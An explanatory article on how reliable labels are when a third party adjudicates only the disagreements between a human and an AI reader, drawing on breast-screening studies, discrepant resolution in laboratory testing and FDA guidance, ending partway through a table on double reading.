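# Adjudicating disagreements between humans and AI: how reliable are the resulting labels?

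## What does it mean to adjudicate disagreements between a human and an AI?

A human and an AI judge the same case separately. If their answers match, that answer stands. If they differ, a third party adjudicates the disagreement by looking at the case and deciding on an answer. People then use the recorded answer to treat a patient, evaluate the AI, or train its next version.

In breast screening, for example, a radiologist might look at a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and find nothing to follow up, while an AI program marks a suspicious area on the same images. A second radiologist then reviews the images and both opinions, decides that the marked area is harmless, and the woman goes home. If the program had marked nothing, she would have gone home without the second review.

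A *reader* is a person or an AI that judges a case before any adjudication, so the first radiologist and the program are both readers. The *adjudicator* is the person, panel or system that decides the cases on which the readers disagree. An adjudicator *overrules* a reader by rejecting that reader's answer. The *adjudicated label* is the final answer for a case, which is the adjudicator's answer if the readers disagreed and their shared answer otherwise.

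Hospitals use the arrangement for quality checks, reviewing finished reports that an AI's output contradicts. Dataset builders use it to label data, and AI researchers use it to grade the output of language models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), for instance, which compares AI systems that grade other systems' answers, the human annotator's label was final if a language model had reached the same answer. Otherwise, an adjudicator decided the label. Much of the arrangement's appeal is that it reduces human work. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* reports that, for photographs of the back of the eye, pairing one person with an AI and calling in another person only when the two differed took 46 to 49% fewer human readings than starting with two people.

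Adjudicators make mistakes too, and they need not be human. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) used a third AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to resolve disagreements between two AI annotators, and then had people check every label, including those on which the annotators had agreed. Adjudicators also can't assume that the human is right. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), reviewers settled disagreements between a human and a language model over which permissions an office AI agent should have. They found the human right ten times and the model right eight times.

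### Four kinds of case

If a task has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a woman needs further tests, every case falls into one row of this table.

| Kind of case | Share of all cases | Does the adjudicator see it? | Adjudicated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers right | *a* | No | Right |
| Only the human wrong | *b* | Yes | Right if the adjudicator sides with the AI |
| Only the AI wrong | *c* | Yes | Right if the adjudicator sides with the human |
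| Both readers wrong | *d* | No | Wrong |

The adjudicator sees only the cases in the middle two rows. The bottom row holds the *shared errors*, cases on which both readers give the same wrong answer, which look the same from the outside as cases on which both are right. If the adjudicator decides a share *r* of the disagreements correctly, the labels are right on *a* + *r*(*b* + *c*) of all cases. Even with a perfect adjudicator (*r* = 1), the labels are right on only 1 − *d* of all cases.

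The size of *d* matters a great deal, and it depends on whether the readers' errors are *independent*, meaning that they coincide no more often than expected by chance. In an invented example, the human is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases and the AI on 40. If their errors are independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 2 cases. The adjudicator receives the other 86 errors as disagreements and can correct all of them. If half of the AI's errors instead fall on cases that the human also got wrong, shared errors rise to 20 and disagreements drop to 50. The readers then agree more often and the adjudicator has fewer cases to review, but at most 98% of the final labels can be right, down from 99.8%.

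Humans and AI are likely to make some of the same errors. A faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for anyone to see, and an AI trained on human labels may have learned the human tendency to miss certain things. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a way to control the quality of labels made jointly by people and AI, lists subtler causes in text annotation. The length of a response, the order of presentation, and knowing which model wrote it can all push annotators towards the same judgement. Agreement that comes from such shared influences is weak evidence that a label is correct, but standard methods treat it as strong evidence.

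*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) provides a real example of the bottom row. It used two AI judges to grade AI tutors on whether they gave in to a student's mistaken belief. The researchers reviewed all 530 disagreements between the judges and a random sample of 100 agreements, and they reversed ten of the agreements.

The table is exact only for yes-or-no tasks. With more possible answers, two readers can both be wrong but still disagree, so the case reaches the adjudicator. *Peerify* (2026) is about checking claims in peer reviews, where a claim can be supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. Neither reader was right in about one disagreement in ten, and the human adjudicator supplied a third answer. An adjudicator who could only choose between the two readers' answers would have had to record a wrong label in each of those cases.

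### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening is the longest-running model of the practice, and it began with two human readers. Screening programmes invite healthy women for mammograms at fixed intervals, and two readers judge each mammogram. If the result is unsettled, either a third reader decides (*arbitration*) or a group discusses it until they reach a decision (*consensus*). In breast screening, the adjudicator is called the *arbitrator*. The outcome is either *recall*, which means calling the woman back for further tests, or a return to routine screening.

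According to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), two readers find cancers that one would miss, but recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would also bring in many more healthy women. The third step, arbitration, exists to filter those women out. England's National Health Service (NHS) states in its guidance for image readers, *Breast screening*, that "the arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading". The arbitrator can keep or drop a flag but cannot add one to a mammogram that both readers passed.

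Screening programmes differ in which cases they send to arbitration. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in Norway, where two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both radiologists give both breasts a 1, the case gets no further review. If either gives a 2 or more, the two discuss the case, bring in a third radiologist if they cannot agree, and then recall the woman or dismiss the finding. Cases that both readers found suspicious are therefore reviewed again too. English services choose their own policy. Some arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every proposed recall. Arbitrating every proposed recall lets arbitrators catch false alarms that both readers raised, but neither policy catches a cancer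 that both readers missed.

The two readings in double reading are also not always independent. The NHS software offers blind reading, which hides the first reader's opinion from the second, but services do not have to turn it on, and paperwork next to the screen may reveal the opinion anyway.

An AI can join this scheme simply by replacing the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They kept the original first reader's decision, replaced the second reader with a Google system, and had 22 working readers, in pairs, arbitrate the cases that each centre's rule would have sent to arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every recall.

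England's EDITH trial, which began in November 2026, is testing AI in live breast cancer screening and should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that women are randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the first, two human experts read the images. In the second, an AI looks for missed cancers after an expert has read the images. In the third, the AI goes before the expert. A human expert reads every image in all three groups, and the final decision is made through standard human arbitration.

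### How later outcomes check the adjudicator

In breast screening, later evidence usually shows whether a woman had cancer. A recalled woman has more imaging and, if needed, a biopsy. A woman who is not recalled may develop symptoms and be diagnosed before her next screening (an *interval cancer*), or that screening may find the tumour (a *next-round cancer*). Researchers can then check who had flagged her and who had overruled the flag.

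A *reference standard* is the best available way of establishing the truth, such as biopsy plus years of follow-up. Warren and colleagues counted a woman as a true case if she was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the mammogram. They counted a woman under 68 as healthy only if she had a second normal mammogram at least two years after the first.

Without the follow-up, the check is circular. Cancers found at screening are by definition ones that the original programme recalled. In Warren and colleagues' data, the two original readers had between them flagged 100% of these cancers, which is no evidence of their accuracy. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* has a similar problem. It counts a case as negative if the consensus meeting recommended no further work-up, so a cancer that the meeting dismissed counts as a correct dismissal.

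Follow-up can also mislead, because a tumour diagnosed two years later may have been invisible, or absent, on the day of the mammogram. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which experts who knew about the later cancer could find it on the earlier images in only 20 to 25% of interval cancers. So even when a later cancer shows that the earlier answer was wrong about the woman, it doesn't prove that anyone misread the images.

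Most other fields have no test like a biopsy to check judgments against. Nothing comparable can establish whether an AI customer-service agent followed company policy, for example. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had two people label 120 episodes independently, without seeing any automated verdict. They disagreed on at least one point in 62 episodes and settled those disagreements in a meeting, with written reasons. The resulting reference standard is careful, but it is itself a set of adjudicated labels.

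Once a reference standard exists, three measures describe how well a reader or a whole programme performs against it. The European Commission's estimates for double reading illustrate them, though they come from studies of film mammography. In these estimates, 7 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the programme flags 6 of them, along with 40 of the 993 women without cancer.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases flagged: 6 of 7, or about 86%. (The estimate is 83% before rounding to whole women.)
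- *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases left unflagged: 953 of 993, or 96%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that prove to be true cases: 6 of 46, or 13%.

The last figure is low because women without cancer outnumber women with it by about 140 to 1, so false alarms can far outnumber the cancers found even when the false-alarm rate is small. The same imbalance makes simple accuracy and agreement rates nearly useless here, because two readers who never flagged anyone would agree on every mammogram and be right about 99.3% of the women.

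All three measures depend on the reference standard. In Warren and colleagues' study, the same AI-assisted readings, after arbitration, had a sensitivity of 92% when only cancers found at screening counted and 49% when interval and next-round cancers counted as well.

### Three uses of the same label

People ask adjudicated labels to do three jobs, and an error in the label does different damage in each.

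The original job is deciding the case. Here a wrong label harms the person it concerns, and the sensible comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. A shared error is bad for the patient, but adjudication did not cause it, since she would have gone home under either reader alone. The bar for an improvement is fairly low. The labels beat the human working alone whenever *r* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*), and beat the AI working alone whenever *r* exceeds *b*/(*b* + *c*). In the invented example with independent errors, *b* is 48 cases and *c* is 38, so an adjudicator who gets 56% of the disagreements right already does better than both. (This treats all errors as equally costly, which in cancer screening they are not.)

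Training is more demanding, because a model learns the errors in its labels too. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but consistent ones do not. If both readers always miss some faint type of tumour, a model trained on their labels will learn to treat it as normal tissue. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people overseeing an AI that is mostly but not always correct, raises the possibility of training later models on the habits of the best human judges, but identifying those judges again requires a reference standard.

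Adjudicated labels are also used to estimate how good the AI is. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) does this for the detection of false statements in AI-written text. Two people re-examined cases where the dataset's own label and two language models did not all agree, and the models were then scored again using the revised labels. The accuracy of such a score depends on whether the errors in the labels match the AI's errors. An adjudicator who makes the same mistake as the AI raises its score by counting a wrong answer as right, while one who leans toward the human lowers it by marking right answers wrong. The labels alone do not show which effect is larger. Label errors also matter more as the AI improves. One wrong label in a hundred has little effect when the AI errs on twenty cases in a hundred, but when the AI errs on only one, there are as many label errors as AI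 errors.

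## How wrong are the labels when only disagreements are checked?

An adjudicator who decides 80% of disagreements correctly may be equally good at catching human mistakes and AI mistakes, or may catch nearly all of one kind and miss many of the other. The labels contain the same number of errors either way, but the AI's score against them can differ greatly. So the single accuracy *r* used above is enough to count wrong labels, but not to judge the AI.

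### A formula for the bias

Take a yes-or-no task again. From here on, capital letters that stand for whoever is wrong replace the *a* to *d* of the earlier table:

- *B* is the share of cases on which both readers are wrong.
- *H* is the share on which only the human is wrong.
- *A* is the share on which only the AI is wrong.

Two more numbers describe the adjudicator, and both are chances of being right:

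- *qA* is the chance of siding with the AI when only the human is wrong.
- *qH* is the chance of siding with the human when only the AI is wrong.

A label can be wrong because both readers were wrong, because the adjudicator backed a mistaken human, or because the adjudicator backed a mistaken AI. Adding these up gives:

**label error = *B* + *H*(1 − *qA*) + *A*(1 − *qH*)**

Now suppose someone scores the AI against these labels. An AI answer counts as an error whenever it differs from the label, which happens only on disagreements that the adjudicator decided for the human. Some of those decisions were right (*A* × *qH*) and some were wrong (*H* × (1 − *qA*)), so:

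**AI's measured error = *A* × *qH* + *H*(1 − *qA*)**

**AI's true error = *A* + *B***

Subtracting the second from the first gives the bias:

**measured − true = *H*(1 − *qA*) − *A*(1 − *qH*) − *B***

The first term is the human's errors that the adjudicator blamed on the AI, and it makes the AI look worse than it is. The second is the AI's errors that the adjudicator excused, and the third is the shared errors that nobody examined. These two make the AI look better than it is. For the human's score, *A* and *H* swap places, as do *qA* and *qH*.

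Every disagreement counts against exactly one reader, so the two measured error rates always add up to the disagreement rate, *H* + *A*, whoever adjudicates. The true error rates add up to *H* + *A* + 2*B*. So if there are any shared errors, at least one reader's measured error rate is too low by *B* or more.

### The same 10,000 cases under different adjudicators

Suppose a human is wrong on 10% of 10,000 cases, an AI is wrong on 8%, and their errors are independent. (These numbers are invented.) Both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.08 × 10,000 = 80 cases, only the human is wrong on 920, and only the AI is wrong on 720. The adjudicator sees only the 1,640 cases on which they disagree.

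| Adjudicator | *qA* | *qH* | Wrong labels | AI's measured error | Human's measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80 | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Even-handed | 0.85 | 0.85 | 326 | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| Favours the human | 0.60 | 0.95 | 484 | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| Favours the AI | 0.95 | 0.60 | 414 | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| *True error rates* | | | | *8.0%* | *10.0%* |

The even-handed adjudicator is right 85% of the time, whichever reader is at fault. It wrongly rejects the AI's answer in 138 of the 920 disagreements where the AI was right, and the human's answer in 108 of the 720 where the human was right. Adding the 80 shared errors gives 326 wrong labels. The AI's measured error count is 750, made up of 612 mistakes that the adjudicator caught and 138 correct answers that it rejected. This is close to the true count of 800 only because the 138 correct answers counted as mistakes offset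 most of the 188 mistakes that were missed.

The adjudicator who favours the human almost always sides with the human when the human is right, but also does so in 40% of the disagreements where the AI is right. This makes 368 correct AI answers look like errors. The AI then appears to be wrong on 10.5% of cases and the human on 5.9%, so the human looks much more accurate, despite being the weaker reader. The labels are still far more accurate than either reader, with 484 errors against the AI's 800 and the human's 1,000. A clinic could therefore be satisfied with this adjudicator's decisions and still draw the wrong conclusion from them about whether to trust its AI.

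When the adjudicator instead favours the AI, they accept 288 of its errors as correct. Together with the 80 errors both readers share, this hides 368 of the AI's 800 mistakes, while the adjudicator marks only 46 of its correct answers wrong. The two readers are now ranked correctly, but the measured gap between them is almost 7 percentage points instead of the true 2. There are fewer wrong labels than when the adjudicator favoured the human, because the AI is alone in error less often than the human, which leaves fewer cases where siding with it is a mistake.

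Even a mild preference for one reader can reverse the ranking. If the adjudicator is equally accurate whichever reader is wrong, and is right with probability *q*, the true gap between the readers is multiplied by 2*q* − 1. At 85% accuracy, the gap of 2 points becomes 1.4. The better reader still appears better as long as *q* is above one half. But if the adjudicator is right 85% of the time when the AI is wrong and less than about 77% of the time when the human is wrong, the human wrongly appears more accurate. If the readers' true error rates were further apart, it would take a stronger preference to reverse the ranking.

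The direction of the bias also depends on how good the AI is. The same even-handed adjudicator can make the measured error too low for a mediocre AI and too high for an excellent one. Suppose that a new version is wrong on only 2% of cases, still independently of the human, and that the even-handed adjudicator reviews the disagreements. The human alone is wrong on 980 cases and the AI alone on 180. The AI's measured error is then 3.0%, which is 1.5 times its true error. Even a flawless AI would have a measured error of 1.5%, or 4.0% under the adjudicator who favours the human, because the adjudicator would sometimes side with the human when the human was wrong.

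We cannot tell from the adjudication records which of these situations applies. With the adjudicator who favours the human, the records would show 1,640 disagreements, of which the human won 1,052. A perfect adjudicator would produce the same records if only the AI had been wrong on 1,052 cases and only the human on 588. The AI is the better reader in the first situation but clearly the worse one in the second. In either situation, the records would be the same whether there were 80 shared errors or 800. The figure of 80 assumes that the human's and the AI's errors are independent, which becomes less plausible once people learn from the AI. Collecting ten times as many cases would multiply every count by ten but leave the percentages unchanged.

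### Discrepant resolution in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories had the same problem when comparing two tests. The standard test for chlamydia was to grow the bacteria from a specimen in cell culture, which rarely gives a false positive but misses some infections. Newer tests, including ones that copy and detect the bacteria's DNA, were expected to find more of these infections. But when a laboratory used culture to judge a new test, it counted every infection that only the new test found as a false positive.

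Errors in the old test can make a good new test look much worse than it is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67%.

Many laboratories responded with *discrepant resolution*. They ran both tests on every specimen, used a third test (the *resolver*) only where the first two differed, and treated every agreement as correct. They then recalculated the new test's accuracy from the revised results. Human–AI adjudication works the same way, with the AI as the new test, the human as culture, and the adjudicator as the resolver. Alonzo and Pepe (1998) report in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* that researchers had used the method since at least 1984 and had applied it to tests for gonorrhoea, tuberculosis,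 hepatitis C and many other infections.

Twelve years later, Hadgu (1996) argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the method overstates a new test's sensitivity and specificity even if the resolver is perfect. The formula above gives the same result for the overall error rate. When *qA* and *qH* are both 1, the new test's measured error is *A* but its true error is *A* + *B*, so the measured error is too low by *B*, the rate of shared errors. Alonzo and Pepe recount that Hadgu, Miller, and Lipman and Astles then worked out the bias in sensitivity and specificity using algebra and numerical examples.

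Checking only disagreements inflates the new test's estimated sensitivity in two ways. An infection that both tests miss is left out of the count of true cases, so it isn't counted as a miss for the new test. A healthy person who tests positive on both is counted as a true case that the new test found.

Discrepant resolution also had defenders. Green and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, found that the bias in specificity was small, and generally smaller than the bias from relying on culture alone. This can be expected for chlamydia, because the new test's specificity is inflated only when both tests wrongly call a healthy person infected, and culture almost never does that. Healthy people also far outnumber infected ones in most studies, so a few mistakes among them barely change the percentage. Sensitivity is more vulnerable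 because there are fewer infected people and culture misses a fair number of them. The new test may well miss some of the same infections when a specimen contains few bacteria.

One set of real data supports both sides. Alonzo and Pepe reanalysed results from 324 patients at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The test being evaluated was an immunoassay, which looks for the bacteria's proteins instead of growing the bacteria. It found 20 of the 23 infections that culture found, a sensitivity of 87.0%. The two tests disagreed on ten specimens. A DNA test resolved these disagreements and agreed with the immunoassay on five of them, which raised the immunoassay's estimated sensitivity to 24 of 26, or 92.3%.

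The DNA test had also been run on the 294 specimens that were negative by both other tests, and it found chlamydia in two of them. Alonzo and Pepe then used a different standard, counting anyone positive by either culture or the DNA test as infected, regardless of the immunoassay result. That put the immunoassay's sensitivity at 24 of 29, or 82.8%, which is lower than the figure from culture alone. One of those 29 specimens was positive by culture but not by the DNA test. Without it, the sensitivity would be 24 of 28, or 85.7%, still well below the 92.3% from discrepant resolution.

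Specificity varied little with the reference standard. It was 97.7% against culture and 99.0% both after discrepant resolution and under the broader standard. These data therefore support the defenders on specificity and the critics on sensitivity.

The two hidden infections made a large difference because there were so few infections altogether. Discrepant resolution never checks the double negatives. If the DNA test had found chlamydia in nine of those 294 specimens (about 3%) instead of two, the immunoassay's sensitivity would have dropped to 66.7%, but its specificity would still have been 98% even if half of the double negatives had been positive.

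Green and colleagues showed that an imperfect resolver can produce larger biases than a perfect one, though in some situations the result is still less biased than the comparison with culture. Alonzo and Pepe were particularly concerned about resolvers whose errors resemble those of the new test, as might happen if both look for the same DNA. In the formula, such a resolver has a low *qH*, which makes the new test look better than it is. The same could happen in human–AI work if the adjudicator is another language model or a person who consults one.

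Hadgu (1999) rejected the defence in *Discrepant analysis*. Using a typical example from the published literature, Hadgu argued that discrepant resolution can overstate both sensitivity and specificity by enough to matter to clinicians. Hadgu's more basic objection was that a new test should have no part in deciding who has the disease. In discrepant resolution, the new test's result helps determine which specimens are rechecked. When the new test repeats one of culture's mistakes, the specimen isn't rechecked, and the mistake stays in the standard used to judge the new test.

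A method with a small, known bias may still be useful, but users of discrepant resolution can't tell from the results alone whether its bias is small. The bias is small if shared errors are rare, and discrepant resolution doesn't check for them. The defenders' case for specificity relied on outside knowledge that culture almost never gives a false positive. A hospital or AI company would need similar knowledge about its own readers, which the adjudicated disagreements cannot provide.

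### Why the score always rises, even when the AI looks worse than it is

The laboratory critics described a bias that makes new tests look too good, but in the 10,000-case example, the adjudicator who favoured the human made the AI look worse than it was. Both can be true because they involve different comparisons.

If nobody resolves the disagreements and the human's answers count as the truth, every disagreement counts as an AI error, which gives the AI an error rate of 16.4% in the example. An adjudicator who always sided with the human would produce the same rate. Any other adjudicator sides with the AI at least some of the time, and each of those decisions lowers the AI's measured error, whether or not they are right. Adjudication can't raise it above 16.4%, because no one revisits the cases on which the AI and the human agreed. The adjudicator who favoured the human lowered the AI's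 measured error from 16.4% to 10.5%, still above the true 8%.

Alonzo and Pepe proved the corresponding result for laboratory tests. After discrepant resolution, a new test's sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) are never lower than they were against the old test alone.

The improvement doesn't measure the resolver's quality. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for companies seeking permission to sell medical tests, points out that even resolving disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the 10,000-case example, a coin would give about half of the 1,640 disagreements to each reader. The AI's measured error would fall from 16.4% to 8.2%, which happens to be very close to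 its true error rate. But the human's measured error would also be 8.2%, which would hide the difference between them. About 900 labels would be wrong, more than if the AI had labeled every case alone.

Resolving the disagreements can therefore move the score closer to the truth or further from it. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented set of 3,000 specimens, on which the new test has a sensitivity of 90.0% when the old test counts as the truth. Applying a perfect third test to a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements puts the true sensitivity at 95.6%. Calculated from the same numbers, discrepant resolution would have given 98.6%. That is 3 points too high, but closer than the unresolved figure, which is more than 5 points too low.

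Resolution helped there because the old test missed 240 infections that the new test detected, while both tests missed only 60. Resolution can hurt when both tests make more of the same errors and the old test wrongly contradicts the new one less often.

### The FDA's example of 220 people

The FDA guidance contains such a case, a hypothetical in which 220 people take a new test and an old one, and a reference standard shows who really has the condition. In practice, a company using discrepant resolution would know the true status only of the people in the middle two rows.

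| New test | Old test | People | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. Both are wrong about seven of those people, six who have the condition and one who doesn't. On the nine disagreements, the new test is right eight times and the old test once.

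The new test detects 44 of the 51 people with the condition, a true sensitivity of 86.3%. Discrepant resolution counts the six people whom both tests missed as healthy, which changes 44 of 51 to 44 of 45. It also counts the one healthy person who tested positive on both as having the condition, which raises the apparent sensitivity to 45 of 46, or 97.8%. Specificity rises from 168 of 169 to 174 of 174.

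Here the resolver made no mistakes. The new test is wrong on eight people, but seven of those errors go undetected because the old test made them too. The two tests' errors are far from independent. The old test misses 11 of the 51 people with the condition and the new test misses 7. If those misses were independent, the tests would share about 1.5 of them, but they share 6.

Side by side, the two invented examples show that the unresolved and resolved figures can each be the better estimate:

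| Example | Sensitivity with the old test as truth | After resolving disagreements | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, 3,000 specimens | 90.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |
| FDA, 220 people | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

A company that saw only the first two numbers in each row could not tell which example matched its situation. In both, the new test's measured sensitivity starts at about 90% and rises by 7 to 9 points once disagreements are resolved. But the true sensitivity is above the unresolved figure in the first example and below it in the second.

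### What the FDA accepts

In its guidance, the FDA says it knows of no scientifically valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a reference standard. It says unbiased estimates require using a reference standard to check at least some of the agreements as well as resolve the disagreements. The FDA also warns against judging a new test by any procedure that uses the test's own results, since that will probably favour the new test. The guidance is not legally binding and covers medical tests with two possible results, but the arithmetic behind it applies equally to a human and an AI.

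The FDA is even more critical of resolving disagreements with a test that is not a reference standard, and considers the results almost worthless for judging the new test. Most human–AI adjudication has this problem, since the adjudicator is usually another fallible person or model. Repeating one of the original two tests doesn't help either.

According to the guidance, resolving disagreements with a reference standard can show that one test is right more often than the other, but not how much more often. That is slightly too strict for the people in the study. The old test was wrong on 15 of the 220 and the new one on 8, a difference of 7. The nine resolved disagreements give the same difference, because shared errors count equally against both tests. But they don't give the ratio of the error rates. Judged by the disagreements alone, the old test seems to err eight times as often as the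 new one, when it errs less than twice as often. Likewise, a perfect adjudicator would show how many fewer mistakes an AI made than the human on the same cases, but not how many it made altogether.

Even a difference that is correct for one group of people may not hold for another. The FDA guidance repeats its example with four times as many people who do not have the condition, keeping the accuracy of both tests the same. The share of the old test's positives that are also positive on the new test drops from 90.9% to 76.8%, only because more of the old test's positives are now false alarms. An AI moved from a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, to a screening programme, where few are, could likewise seem to agree less with its human partner even though neither has changed.

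If a company has no reference standard and cannot construct one, the guidance asks it to publish the unrevised table of agreements and disagreements. The company should report *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement* instead of sensitivity and specificity. These are calculated the same way, but their names make clear that they measure agreement with another test, not accuracy. The company may still investigate the disagreements if it reports the results separately.

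At least some test evaluations now follow this approach. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of an FDA-cleared test for infections in joint fluid, re-examined specimens on which the panel and the comparison method differed, using further DNA tests when enough fluid was left. It reported those findings but did not use them to recalculate the panel's performance. The old method has not disappeared, though. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) write that experts typically advise against it because of the bias, but they list four studies that had applied it or a modified version.

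For a human and an AI, the equivalent would be to publish how often they disagreed and how often the adjudicator sided with each, without using those counts to calculate the AI's accuracy. People are strongly tempted to calculate it anyway, because the revised score tends to look better than the original. Correcting a language model test set by re-examining only the answers that the existing labels mark as wrong is also discrepant resolution. The model's score cannot fall, however careful the re-examination.

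## What do two human readers and an arbitrator miss in breast screening?

The 80 shared errors in the 10,000-case example were an assumption. A laboratory or company that checks only disagreements can't count its shared errors. A breast screening programme can, at least roughly, because follow-up reveals many of the cancers that both readers missed. Screening records therefore show how often two trained people and an arbitrator get a case wrong, which gives a baseline for any arrangement that includes an AI.

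### What became of 487,118 women in Norway

Martiniussen and colleagues followed 487,118 women who attended Norway's national screening programme between 2006 and 2017. A case went to consensus if either radiologist scored it 2 ("probably benign") or higher. The researchers counted the cancers found through recall, the interval cancers of the following two years, and the cancers found at the next screening round.

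| Outcome of the screening | Women | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Next-round cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers passed her | 437,096 | 0 | 735 | 1,650 |
| A reader flagged her, but consensus dismissed the finding | 30,242 | 0 | 117 | 277 |
| A reader flagged her, and consensus recalled her | 19,780 | 3,024 | 59 | 89 |
| *Total* | *487,118* | *3,024* | *911* | *2,016* |

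For 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, one radiologist flagged the woman and the other scored her as normal. If both readers were equally likely to be the one who flagged her, a single reader would have missed 11 or 12% of the cancers that the pair found. The cancers that only one reader flagged were somewhat less advanced than those both flagged. Their median size was 11 mm instead of 14 mm, and 16% of the invasive ones had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 24%.

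If a recall counts as the label "cancer" and everything else as "no cancer", about 4% of the labels were wrong. Most of the errors were false alarms, in which 16,608 women were recalled by consensus but had no cancer diagnosis by the end of follow-up. Further tests could correct those labels within months. The other 2,779 wrong labels belonged to women who were not recalled and later turned out to have cancer. Those labels stayed uncorrected until symptoms or the next screening led to a diagnosis.

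### How often consensus dismissed a real signal

Of the 30,242 women whose findings were dismissed at consensus, 117 had an interval cancer (3.9 per 1,000), compared with 735 of the 437,096 women both readers had passed (1.7 per 1,000). At the same rate as the second group, the dismissed group would have had about 51 interval cancers. After adjusting for age and whether the screening was a woman's first, Martiniussen and colleagues found that the dismissed group had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a next-round cancer.

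Bad decisions at consensus probably don't explain all of the excess. The last row of the table shows 16,756 women who were recalled at consensus and in whom further tests found no cancer. Of these, 59 later had an interval cancer. That is 3.5 per 1,000, almost as high as the rate among the dismissed women, who did not get the extra tests. Some of the tests must have missed a tumour, but women whose mammograms are flagged may also be more likely to develop a new one. Martiniussen and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian review which suggests that both happen. In 43% of the interval cancers that followed a false alarm, the cancer was the same finding that had prompted the recall. The study also counts women rather than breasts, so a flag on the left breast followed by a tumour in the right one counts as a dismissed cancer.

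The same data give a rough measure of how often the adjudicators were right. The two readers disagreed about 35,818 women. At consensus, the adjudicators recalled 697 women who had cancer and dismissed 340 who were diagnosed with it by the next screening, so they recalled about 67% of the women with cancer. (This leaves out the few whom they recalled but whose cancer the tests didn't find.) The figure is 88% if only interval cancers count as misses. The adjudicators dismissed about 77% of the women without cancer.

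Combining these figures into a single accuracy would be misleading. Only about 3% of the women the readers disagreed about had cancer, so an arbitrator who dismissed them all would be right about 97% of the time while missing all 697 cancers. The consensus decisions were right about 76% of the time. An AI that was right 90% of the time on the same disagreements might be much better or much worse than the radiologists.

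### Most of the missed cancers never reached an adjudicator

The women both readers passed had a lower risk than the dismissed women, but there were 14 times as many of them. They accounted for 735 of the 911 interval cancers (81%) and 1,650 of the 2,016 next-round cancers (82%). A perfect consensus discussion could have recalled the 394 dismissed women who later had cancer, but not the 2,385 whom both readers had passed, because their cases were never discussed.

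English data show a similar pattern, and also how often the two readers make the same error. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed 401,682 women at 22 centres. They kept only cases in which the second reader reported not having seen the first reader's opinion. By the end of the next screening round, about three years later, 6,856 of the women had been diagnosed with cancer. At the original screening, both readers had flagged 3,251 of these women, only one had flagged 680, and neither had flagged 2,925.

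The first reader had therefore missed cancer in 49% of the women who had it, and the second reader in 46%. If their errors had been independent, they would have had about 1,550 misses in common, but they had nearly twice as many. Their false alarms overlapped even more. Both readers flagged 9,416 women who had no cancer, compared with fewer than 1,000 expected by chance.

Agreement rates hide the cancers that both readers miss. Quinn and colleagues report that the readers agreed on about 90% of the women with cancer, but in nearly half of those agreements, both readers had judged the woman clear.

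Any two readers would miss tumours that were absent or invisible at the time of screening, so the overlap doesn't show that radiologists share a blind spot of that size. An AI that replaced one reader would miss these tumours too, so 2,925 is an upper limit on how many more cancers a reader with different habits could find.

### What a second reader adds

In the largest English study, *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018) examined what a programme gains by using two readers instead of one. They used a year of routine data on 805,206 women from 33 centres.

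| Who gets recalled | Women | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the first reader flagged | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Everyone either reader flagged | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Those left after arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

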